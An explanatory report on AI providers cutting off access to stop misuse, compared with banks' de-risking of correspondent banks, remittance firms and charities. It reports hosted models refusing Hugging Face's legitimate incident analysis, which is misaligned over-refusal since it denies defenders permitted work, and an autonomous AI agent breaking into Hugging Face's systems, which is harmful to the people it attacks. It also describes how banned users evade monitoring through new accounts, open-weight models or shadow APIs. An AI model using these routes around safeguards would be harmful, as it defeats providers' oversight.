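# Cutting off access to AI models to stop misuse, and what it costs other people

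## What a provider can cut off, and why banking is a useful comparison

Access revocation means that a provider stops a customer from using its AI models. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do this mainly to stop misuse, including fraud, hacking, the planning of violence and the sexual exploitation of children. They may close a single account, or refuse all customers in a country or with a certain kind of owner. Any of these decisions can cut off people who have done nothing wrong, and they do not always stop the misuse. Banks have faced the same problem for longer. From about 2014, officials, charities and researchers argued over banks that had dropped whole trades and regions as customers, and much of the blame was placed on rules against money laundering.

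### How customers reach a hosted model

Most people who use a large AI model don't have a copy of it. They send text to the provider's computers, which run the model and send text back. Individuals do this by logging in to an account with a service such as ChatGPT or Claude. Businesses more often use an API, which lets their software send requests to the model. Each request includes a key, a secret string of characters that identifies the customer. Many companies also buy access from cloud resellers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offer other developers' models alongside their ordinary computing services.

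Revocation depends on every request passing through the provider's machines, where the provider can count, store, scan and refuse it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the controls that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon used in May 2026. All four tie requests to an account and limit how many that account can send. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and Google keeps its logs for 90.

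A reseller adds its own rules, so a firm that uses Claude through Google has to satisfy both Google and Anthropic. For example, Google runs a separate check for suspected child abuse material on images that its cloud customers send to Anthropic's models, on top of Anthropic's own filters. Ansari points out that the customer cannot configure or appeal an added check like this.

None of this works on an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early catalogue of what a developer can do about a model that turns out to be dangerous after release, concedes that the restrictions it describes are "largely unenforceable" for open models.

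### From one refused request to a whole category

Short of withdrawing a model from everybody, a provider has roughly six responses to misuse. In order of severity:

| Response | What it stops | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | One answer | That answer, unless a rewording gets through |
| Warning | Nothing directly | Nothing yet |
| Limiting speed or features | Use at scale, or use of one risky tool | Volume, or the tool |
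| Suspension | All use of the account for a time | Access, until the suspension ends |
| Account ban | All further use of the account | The account, and sometimes other accounts or services |
| Category exclusion | Direct use by anyone who shares the trait | Any chance of service, whatever their conduct |

A refusal can come from the model, which its developer has trained to decline certain requests, or from a classifier, a separate program that scans the conversation for one kind of violation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude. When one detects a likely attempt to write spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer the reply or, in narrow cases, stop the reply.

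Even this mildest response can hurt legitimate users. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), its staff first asked commercial hosted models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the requests contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work on GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves. Hugging Face still recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models, and having a vetted model of one's own in reserve.

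Warnings and limits let the customer keep using the service. A warning from OpenAI does not in itself restrict the account, though further violations may lead to closure. Every account has a speed limit, for billing and capacity as much as for safety. Ansari found that Anthropic allowed customers on its lowest paid tier 50 requests a minute and those on its fourth tier 4,000. Lowering the limit does little to stop a person who needs one dangerous answer, but it does more against misuse that depends on volume, such as the mass production of disinformation. A provider can also remove a single feature. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it judged that the tool could help spammers and built in a way to disable it for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

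Suspending or banning a user cuts off everything, and the argument for going that far is that a determined person can keep trying after a refusal. How much the user loses varies by provider. Anthropic lets people with banned consumer accounts log in to export their data, although it may restrict what they can export depending on the violation. Google closes accounts only as a last resort, after an email, a usage limit and a temporary suspension, but under its *Abuse monitoring* policy for the Gemini API, a closure can extend to "other Google services". Someone who also keeps email and documents with Google could therefore lose far more than access to the model.

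Category exclusion refuses service to everyone who shares a trait such as country, owner, nationality or trade. Unlike the methods above it in the table, it does not consider conduct. Anthropic lists creating an account from an unsupported location among its grounds for a ban, alongside repeated violations of its usage policy. Providers can also do the reverse and grant service, or looser restrictions, only to people who have proved who they are and what they do. This is verified access, which O'Brien and colleagues called allowlisting. They saw its main use in an emergency, when a developer wants to shut out an unknown attacker but keep serving a hospital.

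### The path of one ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out how the company handles accounts it suspects of planning or promoting violence. Suppose a user spends several evenings asking ChatGPT about one building, its guards and its opening hours. Each message might be within the rules on its own. OpenAI's automated systems scan content and behaviour for signs of a violation, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. If the systems flag the account, a trained reviewer reads the conversation in context and looks for patterns over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer examination, or find a violation.

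If OpenAI finds that a user has committed what it calls a bannable offence, it aims to revoke access at once. It may disable the account, ban the person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others, it also notifies the police. OpenAI emails the user a reason for the closure and a link to appeal, though an appeal may not restore the account.

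On paper this procedure is careful, because a person reviews what the automated system flags before any ban. The assurance is weaker for other kinds of violation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, which covers enforcement in general, says only that staff "may review" flagged content and that the company "may notify" the user. The user loses access before they can contest the decision. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* policy, for customers who use OpenAI's models through its cloud, says that Microsoft emails the customer before taking any action, except in severe or recurring cases. This suits a business that may not know one of its users is abusive, but the warning would also help someone planning an attack.

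### False positives, displacement and unequal burden

A false positive is a legitimate user whom a detection system flags for misuse. Hugging Face's staff were false positives when filters mistook their defensive work for an attack, though they lost only some answers and kept their accounts. False positives are a serious problem even for an accurate system because providers ban so many accounts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. Outsiders can count mistaken bans only by how many a provider reverses on appeal, and some people banned by mistake never appeal.

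Displacement is the movement of excluded users to a new account, another provider or another tool. A fraudster who loses one account may open a second under another name, or download an open-weight model and use it without any provider monitoring them. Others buy from a shadow API, an unofficial service that resells access to a provider's models. A ban can still hinder misusers who move, since they may lose time or money or end up with a worse model. But because of displacement, the number of closed accounts is a poor measure of how much misuse has stopped.

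Third, the losses from a cutoff fall hardest on people who have few alternatives or had no part in the misuse. One abusive user could cause an app to lose its model for thousands of others. Anthropic's API customers face this risk because Anthropic bases its warnings on the level of violations across a customer's entire API account. Its *API safeguards tools* guidance advises these customers to assign an ID to each of their users, so that action can be taken against the individual.

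### De-risking and the gatekeeper's incentives

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, which usually come with rules against financing terrorism, require banks to know who their customers are and to watch for suspicious payments. In October 2014 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the international standard for these rules, responded to reports that banks were dropping customers wholesale. It defined de-risking as ending or restricting business with "clients or categories of clients to avoid, rather than manage, risk" (FATF 2014). *Heat versus Light* (Nance, Tsingou and Kay 2021) uses the word only for entire categories, such as money transfer firms or customers in one region. This narrower sense is the one that corresponds to category exclusion in AI.

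FATF objected to the practice. Its standard requires a bank to end a customer relationship only when the bank cannot reduce the risk by other means, judged case by case, and it does not demand "zero failure". Dropping a whole class of customers without seriously considering the individuals goes against the standard. FATF also worried that people who lose their accounts may move their money through channels with little or no regulation, where investigators find it harder to trace.

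Banks and AI providers are both blamed when they serve a bad customer but bear little of the loss when they refuse a good one, so one would expect them to refuse too many people. A bank that serves a money launderer risks prosecution and a fine, such as the $1.9 billion that HSBC paid in 2012. If it turns away an honest money transfer firm, it loses one small account, while the firm and the families who send money through it bear the rest of the loss. Likewise, an AI provider that keeps serving a future attacker will be named in the news, but it loses only a subscription if it bans a harmless crime novelist.

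That expectation is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues feared the opposite error in AI: developers might hesitate to restrict a dangerous model because restrictions cost money, damage their reputation and send customers to competitors. In banking, Nance and colleagues agree that banks cut ties with some regions and sectors, but they find significant reason to doubt the usual explanation, AML enforcement, and point to competition and capital requirements as well. FATF itself named profitability among the motives. If that is right, fear of blame may matter less than the fact that a small account does not earn enough to pay for a proper investigation. The same would apply at least as well to a cheap chatbot subscription.

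*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites banks' identity checks and exclusion of known scammers as a model for vetting users of AI with dangerous capabilities. Ansari compared the oversight of hosted models with financial monitoring, drug-safety surveillance and aviation incident reporting, and judged financial monitoring the closest in structure, though none fits exactly.

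The comparison fails in two places that affect almost every case. Banks act under legal duties and can be fined for breaching them. Britain's regulator, the FCA, requires them to have policies for identifying and managing money-laundering risk, although its *De-risking* guidance says this need not lead to wholesale closures. Most AI bans rest on contract. The customer accepts terms that forbid certain uses, and the provider enforces them. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), which compares several providers' terms, found that they often prohibit getting round a ban as well. Some law does apply. For example, parts of Claude.ai fall under the European Union's Digital Services Act, so Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers its moderation there. But an AI company usually has more freedom than a bank, both to keep a doubtful customer and to drop a good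 one, and no counterpart of FATF insists that it judge customers one at a time.

A bank account is also harder to replace than most AI accounts. Wages, rent and bills run through it, and other banks apply much the same rules. Somebody who loses ChatGPT can usually sign up with a rival the same day, and Hugging Face's staff changed models in the middle of an emergency. A mistaken AI ban therefore harms its victim less, on average, than a mistaken bank closure, but a correct ban is also easier to escape. The harm can be greater for businesses that have built a product on one provider's model, because a sudden cutoff can break the product. O'Brien and colleagues expected such dependence to grow as more users adopted the models and put them to more sensitive uses.

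## How correspondent banks withdrew from whole countries

In the most closely measured case of de-risking, large international banks cut many of their ties with banks in smaller and poorer countries after 2014. Exporters who had not been accused of wrongdoing found it harder to get paid from abroad.

### What a correspondent bank does

Suppose a furniture maker in Bosnia sells tables to a shop in Chicago. The two firms' banks usually hold no accounts with each other, so the shop's bank can't send dollars directly to the furniture maker's bank. Instead, the payment goes through a correspondent bank, which holds deposits for the Bosnian bank, known as the respondent, and makes and receives international payments on its behalf. The shop's bank pays the correspondent, the correspondent adds the money to the respondent's account, and the respondent credits the furniture maker. The banks send each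 other payment instructions over SWIFT, a messaging network for financial institutions. If no single bank connects the shop's bank to the furniture maker's, the money has to pass through a chain of correspondents.

Correspondents also provide letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the exporter once it has proof that the goods have shipped. Without one, a buyer and seller who don't trust each other and couldn't easily sue across a border might not trade.

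Few banks act as correspondents, because each relationship is expensive to set up and maintain. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) cites figures showing that the five largest American banks hold 92% of all American trade finance claims. A bank that loses its correspondent therefore has few others to ask.

The correspondent deals with the respondent and seldom meets the furniture maker. Launderers can take advantage of this, for example by sending money abroad to pay an invoice for more than the goods are worth. FATF's standards require correspondents to vet their respondents and to identify the parties to a cross-border payment, but a lot still depends on how well the respondent knows its own customers.

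### Why leaving can pay

Much of the cost of vetting a respondent is fixed, while the fees shrink in proportion to the respondent's size. The correspondent also faces a small chance of a very large fine. The invented numbers below show how vetting costs, fees and possible fines combine for one correspondent before and after regulators become stricter.

| Invented annual figures | Small respondent, before | Small respondent, after | Large respondent, after |
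|---|---|---|---|
| Fees earned | $200,000 | $200,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Cost of checks | $80,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Chance of a fine | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Size of the fine | $100 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected cost of a fine | $10,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected profit | $110,000 | –$50,000 | $4,200,000 |

The small respondent used to be worth keeping. Now the correspondent expects to lose $50,000 a year on it, even though the respondent's customers are as honest as before. If the respondent has 2,000 business customers and two of them launder money, the correspondent doesn't count the losses that a cutoff would impose on the other 1,998. It keeps the large respondent, which is five times as likely to bring a fine, because the fees easily cover the risk.

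Managing the risk, as FATF wants, may not make the relationship worth keeping. If another $60,000 of checks would halve the chance of a fine, the correspondent would save $50,000 in expected penalties but end up $10,000 worse off.

The correspondent could charge more instead. In the example, a 25% increase in fees would let it break even. Correspondents did raise their fees. Borchert and colleagues surveyed banks in 28 economies in Central and Eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union, the Middle East and North Africa, and those that still had correspondents reported that the cost of the service rose by an average of 35% between 2017 and 2019. But a bank can only set the right fee if it can estimate the risk, and the risk of a criminal charge is hard to express in money. Thomas Curry, who supervised national banks as US Comptroller of the Currency, told Nance and colleagues that the prospect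 of prosecution was "a major motivation for banks".

### Two fines and a shrinking network

HSBC's $1.9 billion penalty in December 2012 was then a record. In June 2014, the French bank BNP Paribas received an $8.9 billion penalty for violating American sanctions against Sudan, Cuba and Iran. It had set aside only $1.1 billion for legal costs. That year the US Department of Justice also made clear that American courts could try cases over any transaction in the world that threatened the integrity of the US financial system. Bankers had thought of correspondent banking as a dull, low-risk business, but now its risks looked high and its margins were still low.

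Public argument followed almost at once. Nance and colleagues searched a large news archive for articles that mentioned both de-risking and laundering, excluding those about pensions, where "de-risking" has another meaning. They found 2,170 articles, 96% of them from after the start of 2014. In June 2014, *The Economist* reported that banks were abandoning whole countries and lines of business because they feared regulators and prosecutors.

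The standard count of correspondent relationships comes from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI) at the Bank for International Settlements. CPMI used SWIFT's records and counted a bank as an active correspondent if it had sent or received at least one message in the year. A bank that served several pairs of countries counted once for each pair, so the totals are of links, not banks.

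CPMI (2023) published the last data in this annual series, which run from 2011 to 2022. The counts for the 22 sub-regions add up to about 125,000 links in 2022, roughly a third fewer than in 2011. The number fell by 47% in Latin America and the Caribbean, 38% in Oceania, 34% in Africa, 30% in Asia and 19% in North America. Melanesia, the group of Pacific countries that includes Fiji and Papua New Guinea, lost 63% of its links and had 564 left. The average Caribbean country had direct links with banks in about 35 other countries in 2011 and 19 in 2022.

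Banks made these decisions one at a time, and even badly hit places kept some links. Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean, lost 78% of its foreign counterparties but could still send and receive payments. More recent evidence comes only from the trade press. *Engineering resilience*, a 2026 article in Trade Treasury Payments, reports that the decline slowed in 2024 and 2025 but that the network remains smaller than before 2014.

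CPMI grouped countries by the size of their economies and found that the number of counterparties abroad fell by 12% for the largest economies and by 20% to 22% for each of the three smaller groups. Very small economies therefore did no worse on average than medium-sized ones. If small profits explained all the withdrawals, the smallest economies should have lost the most. The Pacific and Caribbean islands fit that prediction, but CPMI's averages fit it less well.

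Fewer links did not always mean fewer payments. These are CPMI's figures for five countries that each lost between two-fifths and just over half of their counterparties:

| Change, 2011–2022 | Counterparties abroad | Number of payments | Value of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | –42.6% | +142.7% | +124.0% |
| Argentina | –53.4% | +31.1% | +101.7% |
| Barbados | –48.3% | +52.1% | –20.5% |
| Belarus | –46.9% | –1.3% | –51.7% |
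| Belize | –54.2% | –26.9% | –29.8% |

Albania's payments more than doubled while going through far fewer banks, whereas Belize lost both correspondent links and payments. The figures don't show how much Albania would have traded if it had kept all its old correspondents, or whether de-risking caused the fall in Belize. National totals also don't show who made the payments, since a few big companies can send more money abroad while many small ones stop.

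### What exporters lost

Borchert and colleagues looked at individual firms in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. They used two surveys in which 23 banks in these countries reported how many correspondents they had at different times. They then located the banks' branches and matched each exporting firm in Orbis, a commercial database of company accounts, to the branches in its town. They treated a town as affected once at least one local branch belonged to a bank that had lost a correspondent. In the average affected town, about 60% of branches belonged to such banks.

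The researchers used difference-in-differences because exports from an affected town might have been falling anyway. They took the change in exports at firms in affected towns and subtracted the change over the same years at similar firms in towns that had not yet lost a correspondent. The result estimates the effect of the loss, as long as exports in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. To make that more plausible, they paired each affected firm with one in the same country and industry that had similar exports, assets and productivity. The matched sample had 23,751 firms in 706 towns and cities.

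In the year of the loss, firms in affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export than similar firms elsewhere. After four years the gap had grown to 35.2 points. Export revenue took longer to fall, but after two years it was 53.2% lower, an average that includes firms that had stopped exporting. Firms sold more at home in later years, but not enough to make up the difference, so their total revenue fell. Employment also fell relative to similar firms in unaffected towns, by 3.3% within a year and 11.8% after four years.

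These estimates cover all the exporters in a town, including those whose own bank was unaffected. If firms could easily have moved to an unaffected bank nearby, the average effect should have been small. Borchert and colleagues conclude that small firms can't easily switch banks.

Exporters in towns that had lost no correspondents also became slightly less likely to export as more of their industry was affected elsewhere in the country. Borchert and colleagues suggest that when some suppliers in a country ran into trouble, foreign buyers may have moved all their orders to another country. But firms in affected towns suffered less when many of their domestic competitors were affected too, perhaps because buyers had fewer other suppliers to choose from.

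The researchers' main method showed that exports in the two groups of towns had moved together before the losses, though an alternative method found some small differences. Local wealth, the size of local firms and the state of local banks did not predict which towns would lose a correspondent. Towns that lost more links tended to have larger falls in exporting.

They also compared trade across 17 countries in the year before and the year after the BNP Paribas penalty. Countries where many correspondents left had export growth 8 percentage points lower than countries where few or none did, and import growth 24 points lower. This evidence is weaker, because many other things can affect a country's trade in a single year. It is useful mainly because the result is in the same direction for a larger group of countries.

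The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A newer analysis, which Borchert and De Haas summarised in IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), matched firms to their main bank instead of to every branch in town. Firms whose main bank lost a correspondent were 5.2 percentage points less likely to keep exporting in the short term. After four years, they were 19.8 points less likely to do so, and export revenue was 57% lower. The effect on staying in exporting is still large, though well below the earlier estimate of 35.2 points. The long-run estimates rest on fewer firms because many losses were too recent to follow for that long. When the 2023 version matched firms to their main bank, it had 5,441 affected firms for the first year and 1,422 for the fourth.

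The original paper, *Global Payment Disruptions and Firm-Level Exports* (De Haas, Kirschenmann and Schultz, 2022), found that firms did not replace any of their lost exports with domestic sales, but later versions find that they replaced some. The most recent version, *Broken Relationships* (Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*), reports that small and medium-sized firms suffered most and that some firms closed. The 2024 summary adds that young firms were hit hard, as were customers of banks that had few correspondents to begin with.

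### Whether money-laundering rules caused the withdrawal

Nance and colleagues doubt both that AML enforcement drove de-risking and that the damage was deep or widespread. Their paper came out in 2021, before any of the firm-level versions described above.

The number of correspondent banks was already falling in 2011, before either of the famous fines. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) traces the retreat to the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, after which global banks concentrated on their most important markets and regulators required them to hold more capital and liquid assets. Those requirements made correspondent banking less attractive even to banks that weren't worried about money laundering.

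CPMI's yearly figures partly support this argument. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the number of correspondents fell by 4.1% in 2012, although HSBC wasn't penalised until December of that year. In Africa, the number fell by 0.5% in 2012 and 1.5% in 2013, then by 2.7% to 5.8% every year up to 2022. Eastern Europe followed much the same pattern. So the fines can't have started the decline, but they could have sped it up. The faster decline alone doesn't prove that they did, because banks were still adjusting to the new capital rules in the same years.

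Nance and colleagues also point out that explanations for the decline varied with who was asked. In a 2015 World Bank survey, 95% of large international banks named concerns about money laundering and terrorist financing as a cause, but only 48% of national authorities and 19% of local and regional banks did. The authorities most often named low profitability (64%) and a changed appetite for risk (55%). Just 23% named a country's listing by FATF or another international body.

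None of these groups is a neutral source. Large banks want regulation relaxed, so they have an interest in blaming it for the withdrawals, while regulators have an interest in blaming the banks. Local banks may never learn why a correspondent left. Still, the large banks' answer deserves some weight because they made the decisions.

Local banks gave a different account when Borchert and colleagues surveyed 91 of them in 2019. The most common explanation, at 37%, was that the relationship brought in too little business to justify the cost of extra checks on customers. Another 32% cited stricter enforcement of the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Only 3% cited lower demand from their own customers.

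The 37% answer combines low profits with the cost of compliance, which suggests that the two sides are partly arguing over a false choice. In the invented example, the small respondent becomes unprofitable because its fees are low and because the checks and the expected fine now cost more. The correspondent would have stayed if fees had been higher or if enforcement had not changed, so neither factor can be singled out as the real cause. The distinction still matters for policy, because relaxing AML rules would bring back only the relationships that would be profitable without them.

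FATF has long disputed the view that de-risking is purely an AML matter, which it calls a misconception. It also points to profitability, capital and other prudential requirements, anxiety after the financial crisis and banks' fear for their reputation. Its position has shifted somewhat. According to ACAMS Today, a magazine for compliance professionals, FATF named penalties from supervisors, the cost of AML compliance and banks' appetite for risk as key drivers in its October 2016 guidance. By 2021 it had acknowledged that de-risking could be an unintended consequence of its own standards.

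HSBC was fined for much worse than missing a few suspicious payments. A US Senate investigation found that it had understaffed and sidelined its compliance department, rated foreign affiliates as low risk when the law required the opposite, failed to review transactions that its systems had flagged, and helped customers evade sanctions on Iran. More than $1.25 billion of the penalty was forfeiture tied to the transactions. The whole penalty came to 0.07% of the bank's assets, and its profits rose the following year. BNP Paribas was fined for violating sanctions, which are a separate body of law from anti-money-laundering (AML) rules. The IMF calculated that AML violations made up only 16% of what banks had paid for misconduct of all kinds.

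Even if a well-run bank had little reason to panic, its managers may not have been sure that it was well run, and they couldn't easily tell where a prosecutor would draw the line between carelessness and intent. Sanctions also add to the cost of checking a respondent, whatever statute they come under. The IMF itself acknowledged that the large fines might be affecting how much risk banks would take, even though the banks that paid them had committed serious violations for years. The evidence on the fines therefore weakens the claim that AML rules in particular drove banks to withdraw more than it weakens the broader claim that fear of punishment did.

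Nance and colleagues observe that between 2011 and 2019 the number of cross-border payments rose by about 45% and their total value by about 22%, even as the number of correspondents fell by 22%. The average cost of sending $200 to family abroad fell from about 9.5% of the sum in 2009 to 7.2% at the end of 2017. But they note that the total value of payments fell in 78 of 228 jurisdictions, and that in Latin America and the Caribbean the cost of sending money home rose slightly between 2018 and 2019. They judge the severe cases to be outliers that need their own remedies, and concede that payments might have grown faster if the correspondents had stayed.

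The firm-level research answers part of this. It compares affected firms with similar unaffected ones, which can't be done with figures on total payments, and finds that losing correspondents seriously harmed exporters in four countries. Three of them, Turkey, Hungary and Croatia, are not tiny, isolated economies that Nance and colleagues would class as outliers. The doubts Nance and colleagues raise about deep damage are hard to sustain for small exporters in these countries. These doubts may still be right for many other places and kinds of payment, including money migrants send home.

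The study by Borchert and colleagues provides much less evidence about why correspondent banks withdrew. They attribute the withdrawal to stricter enforcement, and their survey supports them, but their estimates measure what happened after a correspondent left. The estimates would be just as valid if the correspondent had left because of capital rules. The researchers also didn't try to find out whether the banks that lost correspondents had been careless about laundering, so the results can't be read as a false-positive rate.

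Neither group of researchers measured how much dirty money the withdrawal stopped, or how much took another route. When CPMI published its first annual figures in May 2019, its chair, Benoît Cœuré, shared FATF's worry about money taking other routes. He warned that the decline might push people towards "shadow" payment services such as cryptocurrencies, with the greatest risk to the most disadvantaged.

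## How money transfer firms and charities lost their bank accounts

Money transfer firms, which send migrants' earnings home to their families, lost bank accounts while correspondent banks were leaving small countries. The evidence of displacement is better for these firms, because researchers asked them how they moved money after losing their accounts.

### How money reaches Somalia

Suppose a Somali nurse in London wants to send $200 to her mother in Hargeisa. She pays cash to a local agent of a transfer firm, and a partner business in Somalia pays her mother. The two businesses later settle many transfers with one payment, usually through a bank.

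The bank sees the large payment but not the nurse or her mother, so it relies on the firm's own checks. *Remittances to Fragile Countries* (2018), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that this worried banks, some of which feared the authorities would blame them for an illicit transfer even if they had vetted the firm properly.

Banks had more reason to worry about Somalia than about most countries. US Treasury officials told GAO that the country had lacked a functioning government for about 20 years, and that some Somali transfer firms had moved money to help al-Shabaab, a terrorist group.

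But many Somalis had no other source of support. Oxfam estimated that Somalis received $1.3 billion from abroad in 2015, including $215 million from the United States. Hammond, in *Somalia/money transfer*, cites a United Nations study of more than 700 households in the northern regions of Puntland and Somaliland. The study estimated that 42% of the population relied on remittances, and a third of recipients said they could not afford basic food without them. More than 80% of the households depended on a single sender, and 93% of recipients got their money through Somali transfer firms.

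### Barclays and Dahabshiil

Banks began closing these accounts before de-risking became a public issue. *Unintended Consequences of Anti–Money Laundering Policies for Poor Countries* (2015), a report by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, describes closures at individual banks. Sunrise Community Banks, the main bank for firms sending money from the United States to Somalia, closed their accounts in 2011. In 2012, HSBC decided to drop transfer firms in several countries, and it later named its $1.9 billion settlement as a reason.

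In May 2013, Barclays told most of the money transfer firms it still served in Britain that it would close their accounts within about two months. Somaliland Current's *Somalia* reports that the bank planned to keep only 19 of its 165 clients in the business, which fits the think tank's count of more than 140 closures. Colchester (2014) put the number of closures at about 250.

Barclays dropped firms with less than £10 million in net tangible assets. A bigger firm may have more compliance staff, but its assets are weak evidence of whether its customers are laundering money. In a reply to a petition, quoted in FinTech Futures' *Barclays loses High Court battle on remittance closures*, the bank said its general concern was that it "could be punished by our regulators and potentially fined".

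One of the firms was Dahabshiil, which had banked with Barclays for 15 years and was among the largest to specialise in Africa. Its chief executive told the humanitarian news service IRIN that Britain's tax authority had regularly audited the firm's controls against financial crime and found nothing wrong. The head of Tawakal, a smaller firm, said it had approached many banks and none would open an account.

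According to Dahabshiil, Barclays announced its decision on 8 May without consulting the firm and set 10 July as the closing date. It then postponed the closure several times while Dahabshiil went to court.

The money transfer firm Dahabshiil argued that Barclays was abusing a dominant position in the market for banking services to such firms. On 5 November 2013, the High Court ordered Barclays to keep serving Dahabshiil until a trial. Brick Court Chambers' *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays* (2013) explains that the judge found serious questions for a trial about whether Barclays was dominant and had abused its position, but did not decide them.

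The order also depended on who would suffer more from a delay. Bristows' *High Court grants injunctions against Barclays in a non-FRAND competition case* (2013) reports that the court thought compensation would be inadequate, because the firms that sued had not found comparable services at another bank. Barclays was unlikely to lose money by keeping the firms as customers for a few more months.

Barclays and Dahabshiil settled in April 2014 without a trial. Retail Banker International's *Barclays UK agrees deal on Somali remittances* reports that Barclays agreed to keep the account open while Dahabshiil found a replacement. The lawsuit gained Dahabshiil almost a year but produced no ruling that other firms could use.

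Somalis living in Britain had put pressure on the government. They pointed out that Somalia received more from remittances than from aid, foreign investment and exports combined, according to COMPAS's *Saving the lifeline*, a study of their campaign by Oxford migration researchers. In January 2014, the government formed a group of agencies to improve the industry's transparency and reputation, and it helped draft new guidance for banks. Britain and the World Bank also started a pilot scheme to strengthen checks at every stage of a transfer to Somalia. The Center for Global Development couldn't tell whether the guidance had changed how banks saw the risk.

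### Merchants Bank and the American route

After other American banks withdrew, Merchants Bank of California handled 60% to 80% of the money sent from the United States to Somalia, according to an estimate in MFW4A's *US bank ends Somali money transfers* (2015).

In June 2014, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, ordered Merchants to improve its money-laundering controls. The bank threatened to close the Somali firms' accounts that September but kept them open for a few more months. American Banker's *Calif. Bank's Decision Imperils U.S.-Somalia Money Pipeline* reported that Merchants then told the firms their accounts would close on 6 February 2015.

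The OCC denied asking for this, saying that it did not encourage banks to drop whole categories of customers and expected them to assess each customer's risk (Los Angeles Times, *Money transfers cut off to Somalia*, 2015). But Merchants had told its clients that, given the complexity of their business, it "cannot in good faith meet the obligations" of the order. If a bank can't assess customers individually, the only safe way for it to comply is to close their accounts.

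Merchants was cautious and afraid of its regulator, but it had also broken AML law. In February 2017, FinCEN (2017), the Treasury's financial crime unit, fined it $7 million for wilful violations. The OCC (2017) fined it another $1 million for breaching the 2014 order and an earlier one from 2010. The orders had required it to fix every main part of its compliance programme.

BankersOnline's *Former California banker banned and fined* adds that the OCC barred the bank's former chief executive from the industry. He had recruited higher-risk businesses between 2011 and 2014 without building the controls to monitor them. The regulator therefore had good reason to act against Merchants, though its action cut off many families who had done nothing wrong.

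### The World Bank's surveys

The World Bank's *Report on the G20 Survey on De-risking Activities in the Remittance Market* (2015) provides the best-known figures on how common these closures were. It is based on a survey of governments, banks and transfer firms in the G20 countries between May and August that year.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Considered transfer firms adequately supervised |
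|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 19 | 13 | 68.4% | 11 of 13 |
| Banks | 3,000 | 25 | 0.8% | 13 of 25 |
| Transfer firms | 501 | 82 | 16.4% | 72 of 82 |

Of the transfer firms, 28% had no access to a bank account, and 45% said their agents had none. The share of firms that had no accounts closed during the year fell from 67% in 2010 to 42% in 2014. Banks had warned 46% of the firms that more closures were coming.

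These closures rarely seem to have followed proven misconduct. Of the firms, 78% had faced no penalty or other enforcement action, and neither banks nor firms listed the firms' own violations among the top five reasons for closing accounts. Only two governments knew of a bank in their country that had faced enforcement action over its dealings with transfer firms. The firms' clean records suggest that many banks were reacting to the type of business and not to anything a particular firm had done. A clean record doesn't prove that a firm is free of launderers, though, especially where supervision is weak, and nearly half the banks believed it was.

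The Center for Global Development's *Two World Bank Surveys Provide (Imperfect) Evidence that De-risking Might Be Hurting* (2015) warned that firms that had lost accounts may have been more willing to respond, which would make the problem look worse than it was. Some companies also responded once for each country they worked in, so the 82 responses could represent fewer than 82 companies. The World Bank called the banks' answers statistically insignificant, though the transfer firms that took part included some of the world's largest.

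The World Bank's other 2015 survey, on correspondent banking, had better response rates. More than 69% of the banking authorities that answered said transfer firms were among the businesses hit hardest by the loss of correspondent banks. According to the think tank's summary, 15 of 20 international banks reported a decline in their correspondent accounts, but the banks' answers were too inconsistent to show how many accounts had closed overall.

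GAO surveyed a nationally representative sample of American banks, and 193 responded. Only seven of those had served transfer firms working in Haiti, Liberia, Nepal or Somalia between 2014 and 2016, and three of the seven had closed at least one such firm's account. So few banks served these countries that closing one account could cut off a large share of the transfers.

### Charities

Banks had reason to see charities as risky because in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, FATF called non-profit organisations "particularly vulnerable" to terrorist financing. Nance and colleagues say FATF had no real evidence for this. FATF replaced the wording in 2016 after a long campaign by charities.

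HSBC closed the accounts of several charities, including the Cordoba Foundation, a think tank that had received British government money for work on preventing terrorism. The bank said only that serving the foundation "fell outside the bank's risk appetite".

The best survey suggests that delays and higher costs were more common than account closures. In 2016, the Charity & Security Network, an American advocacy group, commissioned a nationally representative survey of US charities that work abroad. Nance and colleagues report that two-thirds had some trouble with banking, but only 15% had it regularly. Almost 37% had wire transfers delayed, 33% paid higher fees, and 26% faced unusual or repeated requests for information. Peacebuilding groups were the most likely to have an account closed.

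Charities named Europe most often as the destination of delayed transfers, well ahead of the Middle East and North Africa, so banks avoiding dangerous countries doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Most charities (69%) thought the problem was staying the same, and 14% thought it was getting worse. These figures count charities that had difficulty, not the aid that arrived late or never arrived. They also don't reflect that a delayed payment matters more in a famine than in an ordinary month.

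### Where the money went

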